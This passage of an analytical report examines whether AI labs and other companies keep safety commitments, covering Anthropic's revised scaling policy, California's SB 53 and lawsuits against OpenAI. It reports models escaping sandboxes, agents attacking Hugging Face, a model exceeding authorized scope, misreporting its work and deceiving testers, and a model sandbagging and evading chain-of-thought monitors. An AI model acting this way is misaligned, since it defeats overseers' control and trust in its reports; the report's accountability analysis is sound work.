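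Whether a company has kept a ban with no end date depends on when someone checks. A check of Google's principles in 2024 would have found the ban still in place after six years, but by 2026 it would have found the ban revised. People can therefore rely on such a promise only for a limited time. A customer or employee choosing Google in 2018 might reasonably have expected the ban to last a few years, but had no basis for expecting it to be permanent.

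### OpenAI holds back Astra

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the clearest case of a lab slowing its own work for safety reasons. On August 7 it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, one of its upcoming models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the top level in OpenAI's framework, and it applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

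OpenAI had another reason for caution because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, according to Heath (2026) in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirms that the company paused certain frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its security and monitoring after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. This continuing expense is harder to fake than a promise to be careful.

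On August 18, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that the company had "always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety and alignment (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). This commitment is vague because "action" could mean almost anything and OpenAI alone decides when capabilities have moved too fast.

Six weeks later, the company did more than that wording required. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026), but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested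 whether it stayed within the scope users had authorized and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

There are two reasons not to give this too much weight. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so OpenAI may have had commercial as well as safety reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. But the company gave up a planned launch of its flagship model while competing closely with Anthropic, and it publicly admitted an embarrassing test result. A company interested only in appearing safe would prefer to avoid both.

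### The dispute over revised commitments

Critics say that a promise dropped when it becomes inconvenient was never worth much. AI Safety Index reviewers called the changes at the four labs "moving the goalposts". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely consider its commitments broken, and that some now dismiss safety commitments from every lab. Williams and Freund add that many people had understood the pause as binding and that Anthropic did not correct them.

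Anthropic's main defense is that one company cannot solve the problem alone. It argues in its new policy that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. One of its executives told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost reports that the company also cited a lack of effective regulation.

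These reasons are plausible but do not show that conditions had changed enough to force the revision. The new policy says of a lone pause that "this situation has not yet arisen". Competition was also foreseeable when Anthropic made the promise, and its footnote had allowed for it since 2024. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, so rivals did not simply fail to follow. A more convincing explanation is that Anthropic learned how difficult the next level of safeguards would be. It cites a RAND report which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

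Others argue that openly revising a commitment is better than quietly breaking it. Williams and Freund, who at first reacted badly to the new policy, describe three choices for a company that cannot put its promised safeguards in place in time. It can pause and fall behind. It can keep the promise on paper and invoke the escape clause, which would tempt it to play down how much risk its own models add. Or it can drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They prefer the third. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

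This argument is right about honesty, but someone who chose Anthropic in 2024 because of its pause commitment still relied on a promise that the company later withdrew. Defenders can reply that the first policy (Anthropic, 2023) was presented as a framework that would "evolve over time", and that the company followed its own rules for changing it. That makes the revision legitimate under the policy, but it also means that the policy's text at any time was only a weak guide to its text two years later.

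*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability that helps show where the disagreement lies. An organization is accountable if others can observe its conduct and a competent body can require it to justify itself and impose consequences. An open revision with a changelog does well on observability. Anthropic also explained itself, but no one could have required it to. The policy doesn't provide for consequences, so the only penalty was a loss of trust.

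In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training, which complicates the claim that no lab can slow down alone. The pause lasted only two weeks and followed a serious incident at the company, so it is little evidence of whether a company could stop for a year. Based on the two companies' 2025 policies, most people would probably have expected Anthropic to pause first, because it was once known for its promise to pause, while OpenAI's framework let it loosen its requirements because of rivals. But days before OpenAI's pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios.

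### Did cheap promises fare better than expensive ones?

Of the ten commitments, companies kept four on time and two late, revised three and broke one. That gives a rate of 60%, or 86% (six of seven) if the revised commitments are left out. The results differ according to what the promise would cost:

| What the company had to do | Kept | Kept late | Revised | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
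| Spend heavily or give up business | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Companies eventually kept all four promises to publish something but only two of the six expensive ones. If the six kept promises were spread at random among the ten, all four publishing promises would be among them about 7% of the time (15 of 210 possible arrangements). This evidence is suggestive at best, and it depends on debatable coding. If a stricter coder marked xAI's framework as broken, a pattern at least as favorable to publishing promises would arise by chance about 26% of the time. The ten cases are also not a random sample. In the larger Seoul group, six of the 16 signatories were missing from METR's list, which is a reason not to trust the perfect score for publishing promises.

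These cases don't fully separate the effect of a promise's wording from the effect of how much it required of the company, because most of the dated promises also required little. The exception is OpenAI's 20% pledge, which specified an amount and a period but required a lot, and OpenAI did not keep it. Anthropic and OpenAI also kept promises that depended on test results, Anthropic by activating ASL-3 and OpenAI in its decision on Astra.

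A better explanation may be that companies keep commitments when they can foresee a limit to the cost. Anthropic had worked on the ASL-3 safeguards for months before it needed them and found the cost reasonable, and OpenAI could replace the shelved model within weeks. Companies revised their promises to pause until safeguards were adequate, which might take years, and to ban weapons work, which gives up revenue for as long as the ban stands. Ten cases cannot establish this pattern, but a checker can still ask of any new commitment how much the company could lose at most by keeping it, and whether the company has ever given up that much for safety before.

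## When the law holds a company to its published safety policy

A company that broke or revised a voluntary safety commitment usually risked little more than lost trust. Since January 2026, California can fine the largest AI developers for failing to follow their own published policies. Authorities can also use older laws against deception, which cover what a company tells its customers even when no statute required it to say anything.

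### What SB 53 requires

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) was the first state law specifically on the safety of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Its main duties, set out in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, require a large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards that follow from them, and the risks of using its models internally.

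The law leaves developers to set their own thresholds, but they have to follow the rules they choose. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune.

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its framework, including the results. It can put the summary in the system card. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

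A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of making a material change. This rule would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, because Anthropic published the new policy and gave its reasons.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether a large developer follows its framework. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators added this exemption by amendment and lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The exemption covers only statements, so it does not protect a developer that fails to follow its framework because of an honest misreading.

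The maximum penalty is now $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that counts as large. Such a fine would rarely exceed the profit from a major release, so much of the law's force probably comes from the publicity and investigation that a lawsuit would bring.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It creates an oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, the regulator that discovered Coinbase's alerts had been reviewed badly. An office that can examine companies routinely may find breaches that an attorney general would hear about only after an accident.

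The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to a "state-of-the-art" safety framework, which the code defines as one that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025). The code therefore sets a standard for a framework's content, while California's SB 53 mostly holds a company to whatever it wrote. This means a vague framework could meet SB 53's requirements but not the code's.

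### The missing risk tiers

The most detailed public accusation under SB 53 concerns OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for both California and the EU and published in May 2026. The framework lists four categories of severe risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It also describes risk tiers, numbered one to three, for judging how dangerous a model is.

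In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had then released three models without publishing a tier for any category: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers. In the cards, OpenAI rated the models under its older Preparedness Framework instead.

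The two frameworks overlap only partly:

| Risk | Governance framework | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Three tiers | Rated |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Three tiers | Biological and chemical capabilities rated |
| Harmful manipulation | No tiers | Not rated |
| Loss of control | Three tiers, mostly "exploratory" | Only AI self-improvement rated |

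The allegation is weakest on manipulation, because OpenAI never defined any tiers for it and so could not have assigned one. OpenAI wrote that it was still developing its approach and that monitoring a model after release might work better than testing it beforehand.

For cyberattacks, the missing tier makes little practical difference because a reader can work it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the top level of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI defines in almost the same terms as tier 3 in the governance framework.

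The serious omission concerns loss of control. The Astra card discusses this danger at length but doesn't give OpenAI's judgment of the evidence. A model reaches tier 2 if, among other things, it can reliably avoid detection, including by systems that monitor its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. These results might place Astra in tier 1 or tier 2, depending on whether "sometimes" counts as "reliably".

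OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, while the governance framework explained how its practices matched specific legal requirements. OpenAI had described the two documents in much the same way in May, before the accusation. But it had also stated in the governance framework that this document, not the Preparedness Framework, was its framework under the California law. Following the Preparedness Framework therefore helps OpenAI only if that also fulfills its commitments in the governance framework.

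### What a regulator would have to decide

A regulator would first have to decide whether OpenAI promised to assign tiers at all. In one passage, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". In another it wrote, without that qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI could cite the first passage to argue that tiers for loss of control were not yet practicable, but assigning none is harder to reconcile with the second.

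The regulator would also need to know whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. According to the framework, OpenAI records its results in a separate model report and publishes details in system cards "or in other reporting". If it assigned tiers but never published them, the dispute is about whether its public summaries included the results that SB 53 requires. If it never assigned them, the dispute is about whether it followed its framework. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, but an attorney general could find out with a subpoena. Until someone does, a checker should record the commitment as "not established".

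The maximum penalty would depend on how violations were counted. It would be $3 million if each release counted as one violation. If each of the three categories with defined tiers counted separately, it would be $9 million, about 0.2% of what Binance had to pay in 2023.

By early December 2026, no regulator had announced a case over the missing tiers, and OpenAI did not seem to have changed its practice. The Astra card's change log lists six updates up to September 29, two weeks after the allegation became public, and none added tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, still assesses capabilities by the Preparedness categories.

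### California's deception suit

California sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July attack on Hugging Face, using older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, while failing to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped, and that the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days.

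No court has tested these allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major lab had found. He added that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. These steps may show that OpenAI responded well to the attack, but they do not answer the claim that its earlier assurances were misleading.

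The unfair competition law carries a penalty of only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, so it would take 400 violations by one defendant to reach the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53. But the state is also seeking court orders and any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations, which could cost the company far more.

The investigation has already produced a figure that outsiders did not have. The state says OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents during testing more than 80 times, while it had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents. A checker relying on OpenAI's publications would therefore have found about a third of them, though the two counts may define an incident differently. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. The record still contains much less evidence than the one prosecutors assembled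 for the fraud charges over FTX's statements.

### The other states and the Federal Trade Commission

At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. According to Boone, they allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. These allegations are also untested. OpenAI answered in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

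SB 53's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, so it would not apply to most of this. Part of the deception the states allege is the chatbot's own behavior, such as pretending to be compassionate. Even if the states win, the verdicts might therefore provide little evidence about whether OpenAI's published safety policies are reliable.

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the inquiry began in the summer, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The agency was reportedly drafting demands for documents and testimony, but as of October 7 no one had reported that it had sent them. It had not announced whether it was investigating deception,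 unfairness or both. It planned to ask METR, which had investigated the attack, for information.

To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that mattered to them. A company also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If a lab tells business customers that its agents run in "isolated" environments, the FTC can ask what the lab knew about the isolation when it made the claim. A statement like "We care deeply about safety" contains almost nothing the FTC can test. A threshold in a technical policy is specific enough to test, but the FTC might struggle to show that it influenced ordinary consumers, since few of them will have read it.

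To win an unfairness case, the FTC has to prove that a practice seriously harmed consumers or probably will, that they had no reasonable way to protect themselves, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh the harm. A company could lose such a case even if everything it had published was true, so the checker has to check which legal theory the agency used before changing any entry about the company's claims.

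### The incentive to write vaguer policies

Liability should make safety statements more informative because it mainly penalizes companies whose statements are false, but companies can limit their liability by choosing vague wording. Suppose one developer writes, "We publish a risk tier for every new model," and another writes, "We publish risk tiers where appropriate." Each then releases three models without tiers. The first has broken its promise three times, while the second may not have broken its promise at all, even though they behaved identically. A cautious lawyer would recommend the second wording, and the public would learn less from it.

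OpenAI's documents fit this concern. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework seemed to require. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected that reading but called its own wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk was combined with the ability to work independently for long periods, an ability it believed the model lacked.

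Three months later, OpenAI named the new governance framework, which promises "appropriate" safeguards, as its framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework is firmer on at least one point, since it required safeguards for Astra even inside the company. Constantin reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August. OpenAI could argue that SB 53's 30-day rule does not apply to that document because it is separate from the SB 53 framework. The ban on false statements would still apply to what OpenAI says about the Preparedness Framework, because the ban covers any statement about managing catastrophic risk.

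This timing does not establish a motive. OpenAI needed a document that would also serve the EU code, and tests for loss of control really are immature. Companies also wrote vague policies before the law existed. Stelling and colleagues found many untestable commitments in 2025, and both Google DeepMind and OpenAI had loosened their frameworks months before California enacted SB 53.

Some evidence points the other way. In the Astra card, OpenAI volunteered that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that the lack of observed failures did not show the model was reliable. A company worried about making misleading statements would make this kind of correction, though OpenAI may have made it for scientific reasons.

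OpenAI also asked California in August to make SB 53 stricter, after opposing the bill before it passed, according to the blogger Alex Goryachev. In June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, it had proposed writing SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws into federal law. Asking for regulation places little burden on a company until the regulation passes, and a large company may prefer one national rule to several state ones. Still, these requests suggest that keeping its obligations loose is not OpenAI's only aim.

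Liability could also discourage companies from admitting risks. In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, under the same unfair competition law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens largely with the companies' own warnings. It cites Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a filing in which Anthropic told prospective investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

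The suit is untested, but company lawyers will have noticed which sentences it quotes. Companies will probably keep warning investors, because they can also be sued for hiding serious risks. Executives have no such reason to keep giving frank estimates in interviews, and may do so less often.

Regulators can limit companies' incentive to be vague by writing the key definitions themselves. KuCoin's plea agreement defined "U.S. User", which left the exchange little room to reinterpret its promise. SB 53 could similarly require developers to publish a rating for each kind of catastrophic risk, on a scale set by someone else.

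## Testing statistically whether wording predicts conduct

Vaguer policies would deprive the public of useful information only if wording predicts conduct. Neither industry has enough companies to settle whether it does. The comparison of exchanges above covered five, and the latest AI Safety Index covers nine AI companies. Researchers have tested the same idea on hundreds or thousands of ordinary companies, using public pledges, remarks to investors, annual reports and codes of conduct. Their results don't carry over directly to crypto or AI, but they show which kinds of statement have been associated with better conduct and how a statement can look more informative than it is.

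### A pledge by 181 chief executives

On August 19, 2019, the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a new Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation. The association had previously held that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The 181 chief executives who signed the new statement committed to serving employees, communities and other groups as well, and to protecting the environment.

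*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) compares 141 listed companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 Statement on the Purpose of a Corporation with 3,961 that did not. The comparison covers federal penalties above $5,000 in 2018, the last full year before the statement, and in 2020, the first full year after it.

The signatories were among the largest companies in their industries, and a company with more workplaces has more chances to break a safety rule, so a plain comparison with other companies would have been unfair. The researchers therefore used entropy balancing, which weights the other companies so that, as a group, they resemble the signatories.

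Suppose the average signatory is worth $100 billion and the only three companies that did not sign are worth $20 billion, $60 billion and $160 billion. Their plain average is $80 billion. Weights of 23%, 28% and 49% raise it to about $100 billion. Other weights would also work, such as 43% for the smallest company, 0% for the middle one and 57% for the largest. Entropy balancing uses the weights closest to equal, so that the comparison depends as little as possible on a few companies. Raghunandan and Rajgopal did this for twelve financial characteristics at once, including market value, profitability and debt, and matched both the average of each one and how widely it varied.

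Even after this adjustment, signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely to have committed a violation. Companies in the balanced sample had at least one violation in 54.3% of the years studied, so the gap corresponds to violation rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for their peers. The gap was 14.3 points for labor violations and 10.8 points for environmental ones. It did not narrow after the companies signed. For these outcomes, the likelihood ratio of signing was below 1, so a signature was weak evidence that a company would commit violations.

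The fines were usually small, but the violations were not necessarily minor. The median fine for a workplace safety violation was less than $10,000 because federal law limits such fines and does not allow higher ones when a violation kills a worker. The researchers found no significant difference in major labor settlements or in securities law sanctions and settlements.

Weighting corrects only for what researchers measure. If signatories had more factories than peers of the same market value, inspectors would have found more violations at signatories even if their factories were just as safe. The results held when the researchers matched companies on number of employees instead of market value, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

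The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, so a second comparison used 2017–2018 and 2020–2021. It also showed no improvement, but these few years are still a short time for a large company to change.

### The same signatories, measured differently

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the same statement. They argue that signing was a signal of sincerity, because a chief executive who signs and then mistreats employees risks public shaming. Executives who never meant to honor the statement face a greater risk of this, so signing should be less attractive to them.

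The main evidence comes from commercial ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. Signatories scored significantly higher than other companies in six of seven categories in 2019, and again in 2021. Their scores for treatment of communities also improved more than other companies' scores. The improvement in their scores for treatment of employees was less reliable, because it was not statistically significant by the usual standard in most of the alternative calculations.

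Like Dammann and Lawrence, Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that rating agencies scored signatories higher. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite their earlier finding that such ratings rise with how much a company discloses and are unrelated to its violations or emissions. If so, signing the statement and earning a high rating may both reflect how good a company is at publishing things. Dammann and Lawrence used ratings for separate categories, which fit the statement better than an overall rating, but a company can also raise a category rating by disclosing more.

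Dammann and Lawrence's other outcome avoids this weakness because it does not depend on a rating agency's judgment. They checked whether companies ended their business in Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and signatories were 1.8 to 1.9 percentage points more likely than other companies to do so.

However, the result depends heavily on the method. When Dammann and Lawrence also counted companies that suspended or scaled back their Russian business, the difference lost statistical significance in some calculations. A simpler statistical model put the effect at between 9.7 and 33 points. Leaving Russia is also only loosely connected to the statement. Dammann and Lawrence read an implicit commitment to human rights into it, but someone listing in 2019 what would break the pledge probably wouldn't have included staying in Russia.

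The violations are the better test of a broad pledge like this one, because the statement mentioned employees and the environment and the evidence came from government agencies. But the Russian result is a reason not to conclude that the signature meant nothing.

### What managers say about pollution

More specific talk has predicted conduct better. In *Do Managers Walk the Talk on Environmental and Social Issues?*, Chava, Du and Malakar (2021) studied earnings calls, where managers present results and answer analysts' questions. Using a language model, they compiled a list of 614 environmental and 697 social phrases and counted how often managers used them between 2007 and 2019. They could match 1,067 companies to the toxic releases that factories report to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

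When managers talked about the environment more than usual, their company's toxic releases tended to be lower that year and the next, but the link then faded. These companies were also more likely to report steps to prevent pollution, such as better maintenance. Companies report their own releases, but the agency audits the figures and can penalize false reports.

"More than usual" is relative to the same company in other years, and the researchers also adjusted for trends in its industry. This keeps a refinery from looking bad merely because refineries pollute more than software companies. The study suggests that a company releases less pollution around the time its managers talk more about the environment. It does not show that companies whose managers talk more about the environment are cleaner than those whose managers talk less, which someone choosing between two companies would want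 to know.

The study cannot establish that the talk caused anything. Profitable companies may have more money for cleaner equipment and more good news to discuss, and managers may have been describing equipment they had already bought. Neither explanation would matter much to an outsider who only wants a forecast, as long as the call came before the pollution figures.

Later research suggests that unscripted remarks are the most informative. *Do firms walk the climate talk?* (Dzieliński, Eugster and colleagues, 2022, revised March 2026) examined 4,921 companies worldwide from 2002 to 2024. It estimated how much climate talk to expect from a company's characteristics, and found that talk beyond this amount predicted lower carbon dioxide emissions. The link was strongest for answers to analysts' questions. An earlier version reported that after the 2015 Paris climate agreement, only these answers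 still predicted changes in emissions, because climate had become a routine topic in prepared remarks. Malakar (2023), in *Essays on Responsible and Sustainable Finance*, similarly found that the link between talk and performance was weaker at companies whose managers more often avoided answering.

These findings fit the theory of cheap talk. Any company can copy a paragraph about climate into a script, but a manager with nothing to report will find it harder to answer a detailed question on the subject. Raghunandan and Rajgopal similarly explain why their results differ from those of Chava and colleagues by noting that remarks on calls often respond to analysts, which gives managers less opportunity to advertise. A published safety policy is more like a prepared script than an answer, since lawyers and press officers can edit every line.

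Dzieliński and colleagues also found that in industries such as energy, where cutting emissions is slow, the reductions appeared only over longer periods. A test that stopped after one year would have wrongly classed those companies' talk as empty.

Some studies find no link. Attig, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Word Speaks Louder than Action*, concluded that executives exaggerate their companies' social responsibility on calls around the turn of the year, and that this talk is unrelated to later performance. *Neither Purpose Nor Profit* (2024) reports that climate talk on calls is not associated with better environmental or ESG scores, and that it predicts lower earnings and sales growth. The doubts about ratings apply to the finding on scores as much as to Dammann and Lawrence's favorable one. On balance, the evidence for a link is better where researchers measured pollution directly, but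 that evidence concerns talk about one concrete subject, not general assurances of good conduct.

### Ethical language and unclear codes

General language about ethics is a less reliable sign of good conduct. Loughran, McDonald and Yun (2009), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, counted ethics-related terms in American companies' annual reports from 1994 to 2006. Companies that used these terms were more likely to be "sin" stocks (such as tobacco and gambling companies), to face class action lawsuits and to score poorly on corporate governance.

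Loughran and colleagues infer that managers who portray their company as ethical are more likely to be misleading the public. But companies may have more innocent reasons to discuss ethics. A tobacco company may be answering critics who keep raising the subject, and a company being sued may have to describe an internal ethics investigation. Either way, investors had no reason to find these terms reassuring.

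A pattern from those years may not hold now. Loughran, McDonald and the business ethicist James Otteson later studied the ethics documents of 350 large companies and found that the language had become more moral, or at least more moralizing, according to the University of Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. If most companies now write this way, ethical terms distinguish them less than before.

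Climate reports have a similar problem. *Discourse vs emissions* (Hassani, Bahini and Mushtaq, 2025) used language models to classify reports from 828 US-listed companies and found that the reports were much alike in style. Numerical targets, such as pledges to reach net-zero emissions, had little to do with the tone of the surrounding text. The study covers a single year, so it cannot show what the companies did later, but it suggests that a company's tone is a poor guide even to what it has promised.

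Clarity might predict conduct better than ethical vocabulary does. In *The Deception Spiral*, Markowitz, Kouchaki and colleagues (2021) examined 188 codes of conduct from large American manufacturers and gave each an obfuscation score. The score rose with jargon, abstract wording and terms of cause and effect, and fell with positive words and ease of reading. Companies with known ethics violations had less clear codes, even after the researchers controlled for size and financial resources. Each additional point on the obfuscation score was associated with about 8% higher odds of a violation.

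The score is crude because it counts any word missing from a standard dictionary of common terms as jargon, so "honesty is crucial" contains more jargon than "honesty is important". The violations came from searches of news and internet sources, which turn up more violations at companies that reporters watch closely. The study also does not show that the unclear code came before the violation. A company might have had lawyers rewrite its code after a scandal.

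One of the four authors, Francesca Gino, has had other papers retracted. The three researchers who write the blog Data Colada presented evidence of data tampering in four of those papers, and Gino sued them and Harvard University. Two of her co-authors on this study said that she took no part in collecting its data. They were responding to Many Co-Authors, a project that records where the data in Gino's papers came from. One of them, David Markowitz, wrote in July 2023 that research assistants at Harvard Business School had compiled the codes and that an independent statistician there had analyzed the results. Many Co-Authors has not vetted these answers, so readers should check for later notices from the journal before relying on the study. Even if the data are sound, the finding describes companies already known to have misbehaved and does not show that unclear wording can predict which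 companies will misbehave.

### What a call adds to public facts

A good test of prediction must check whether words reveal anything that an outsider could not learn more easily elsewhere. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) tests this for restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. Most restatements correct errors rather than fraud, so the study tests whether a call contains a warning, not whether managers were lying.

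The researchers started from 8,903 notices from companies announcing that investors should no longer rely on earlier accounts. Few of these companies had a transcript of a call from the year before, and 109 calls remained after further checks. For each call, they chose two control calls by companies with no known restatement. The controls came from the same quarter and, in 192 of 218 cases, the same industry. A boom, a recession or a change in accounting rules would therefore usually affect a company and its controls alike.

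One statistical model used only the words of the call. Another instead used public facts about the company, such as its size, age, growth and losses, and whether it had recently changed its auditor or warned that a report would be late. The researchers tested each model only on companies it had not been trained on.

They measured success by AUROC, which here is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. Suppose a model gives a company that later restated its accounts a risk score of 60, and gives its two controls 40 and 70. It has ranked one pair correctly and the other wrongly, so it scores 0.5 on this set, no better than tossing a coin. A perfect model would score 1. The study has 218 such pairs:

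| What the model used | AUROC | Correct pairs out of 218 (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| The words of the call | 0.628 | 137 |
| Public facts about the company | 0.651 | 142 |
| Words and public facts | 0.651 | 142 |
| A language model reading the call with names removed | 0.665 | 145 |
| The same language model given only the name and date | 0.651 | 142 |

Managers' words alone predicted accounting trouble better than chance. Public facts predicted it slightly better, and adding the words to them did not detectably improve the prediction.

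Much of the word model's score came from recognizing a type of company. In 2021, a statement by SEC staff about accounting rules led to a wave of restatements at businesses that had reached the stock market by merging with a SPAC, a shell company created for that purpose. Without the SPAC-related cases, the model's score fell to 0.562, no longer clearly better than chance. Calls from two to three years before the restatement notice gave about the same score as the last call before it, which suggests that the model was detecting lasting features of the companies more than an approaching problem.

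The researchers call the study inconclusive on whether adding the words improves prediction. They had decided beforehand to rule out a useful gain only if the whole 95% interval for the gain lay below 0.05. When they retrained the models on repeated random samples of their data, the interval ran from −0.05 to 0.11. A gain of 0.11 would raise the score from 0.651 to about 0.76, or 24 more correct pairs. In a separate analysis that controlled for the public facts, a higher word score still went with somewhat higher odds of a restatement.

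### Why removing the name does not make a language model blind

Language models could make such studies much cheaper by scoring thousands of statements for how risky the companies sound. Efe and colleagues tried two models, and the larger one seemed to do this best. Adding its score to the public facts raised the AUROC by 0.069 (interval 0.01 to 0.13).

The researchers had removed the names of companies and people, but when they asked the model which company was speaking, it gave the exact stock ticker for 66% of the transcripts. None of those transcripts contained the ticker, so the model must have recognized the company from what managers discussed. Under a looser standard for a correct answer, removing every capitalized word, number and year only reduced the share of companies it recognized from 75% to 63%.

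This is a serious problem because the model came out in 2026, after the restatements, and its training data may have included reports of them. When the researchers gave it only the company's name and the date of the call, it did nearly as well as when they gave it the whole transcript. The transcript seemed to add something to the name-only score, so part of the gain may still have come from the text of the call, but the interval for that addition included zero.

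The companies in this report are even easier to recognize. To anonymize a 2021 FTX blog post, a researcher would have to remove the names of the company, its FTT token, its products and its executives, and a current model might still identify it. A safety policy that mentions AI Safety Levels is identifiable as Anthropic's. If a model calls the FTX post suspicious, that judgment may reflect what it learned about the trial rather than the post's wording. Human experts have the same problem, though they can at least say which companies they recognized.

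A language model whose training ended before the outcome could not have learned the outcome in training. It is safest to score the wording before anyone knows the outcome, and researchers can still do this for AI labs' future conduct.

### A test for AI labs

Such a test could go as follows:

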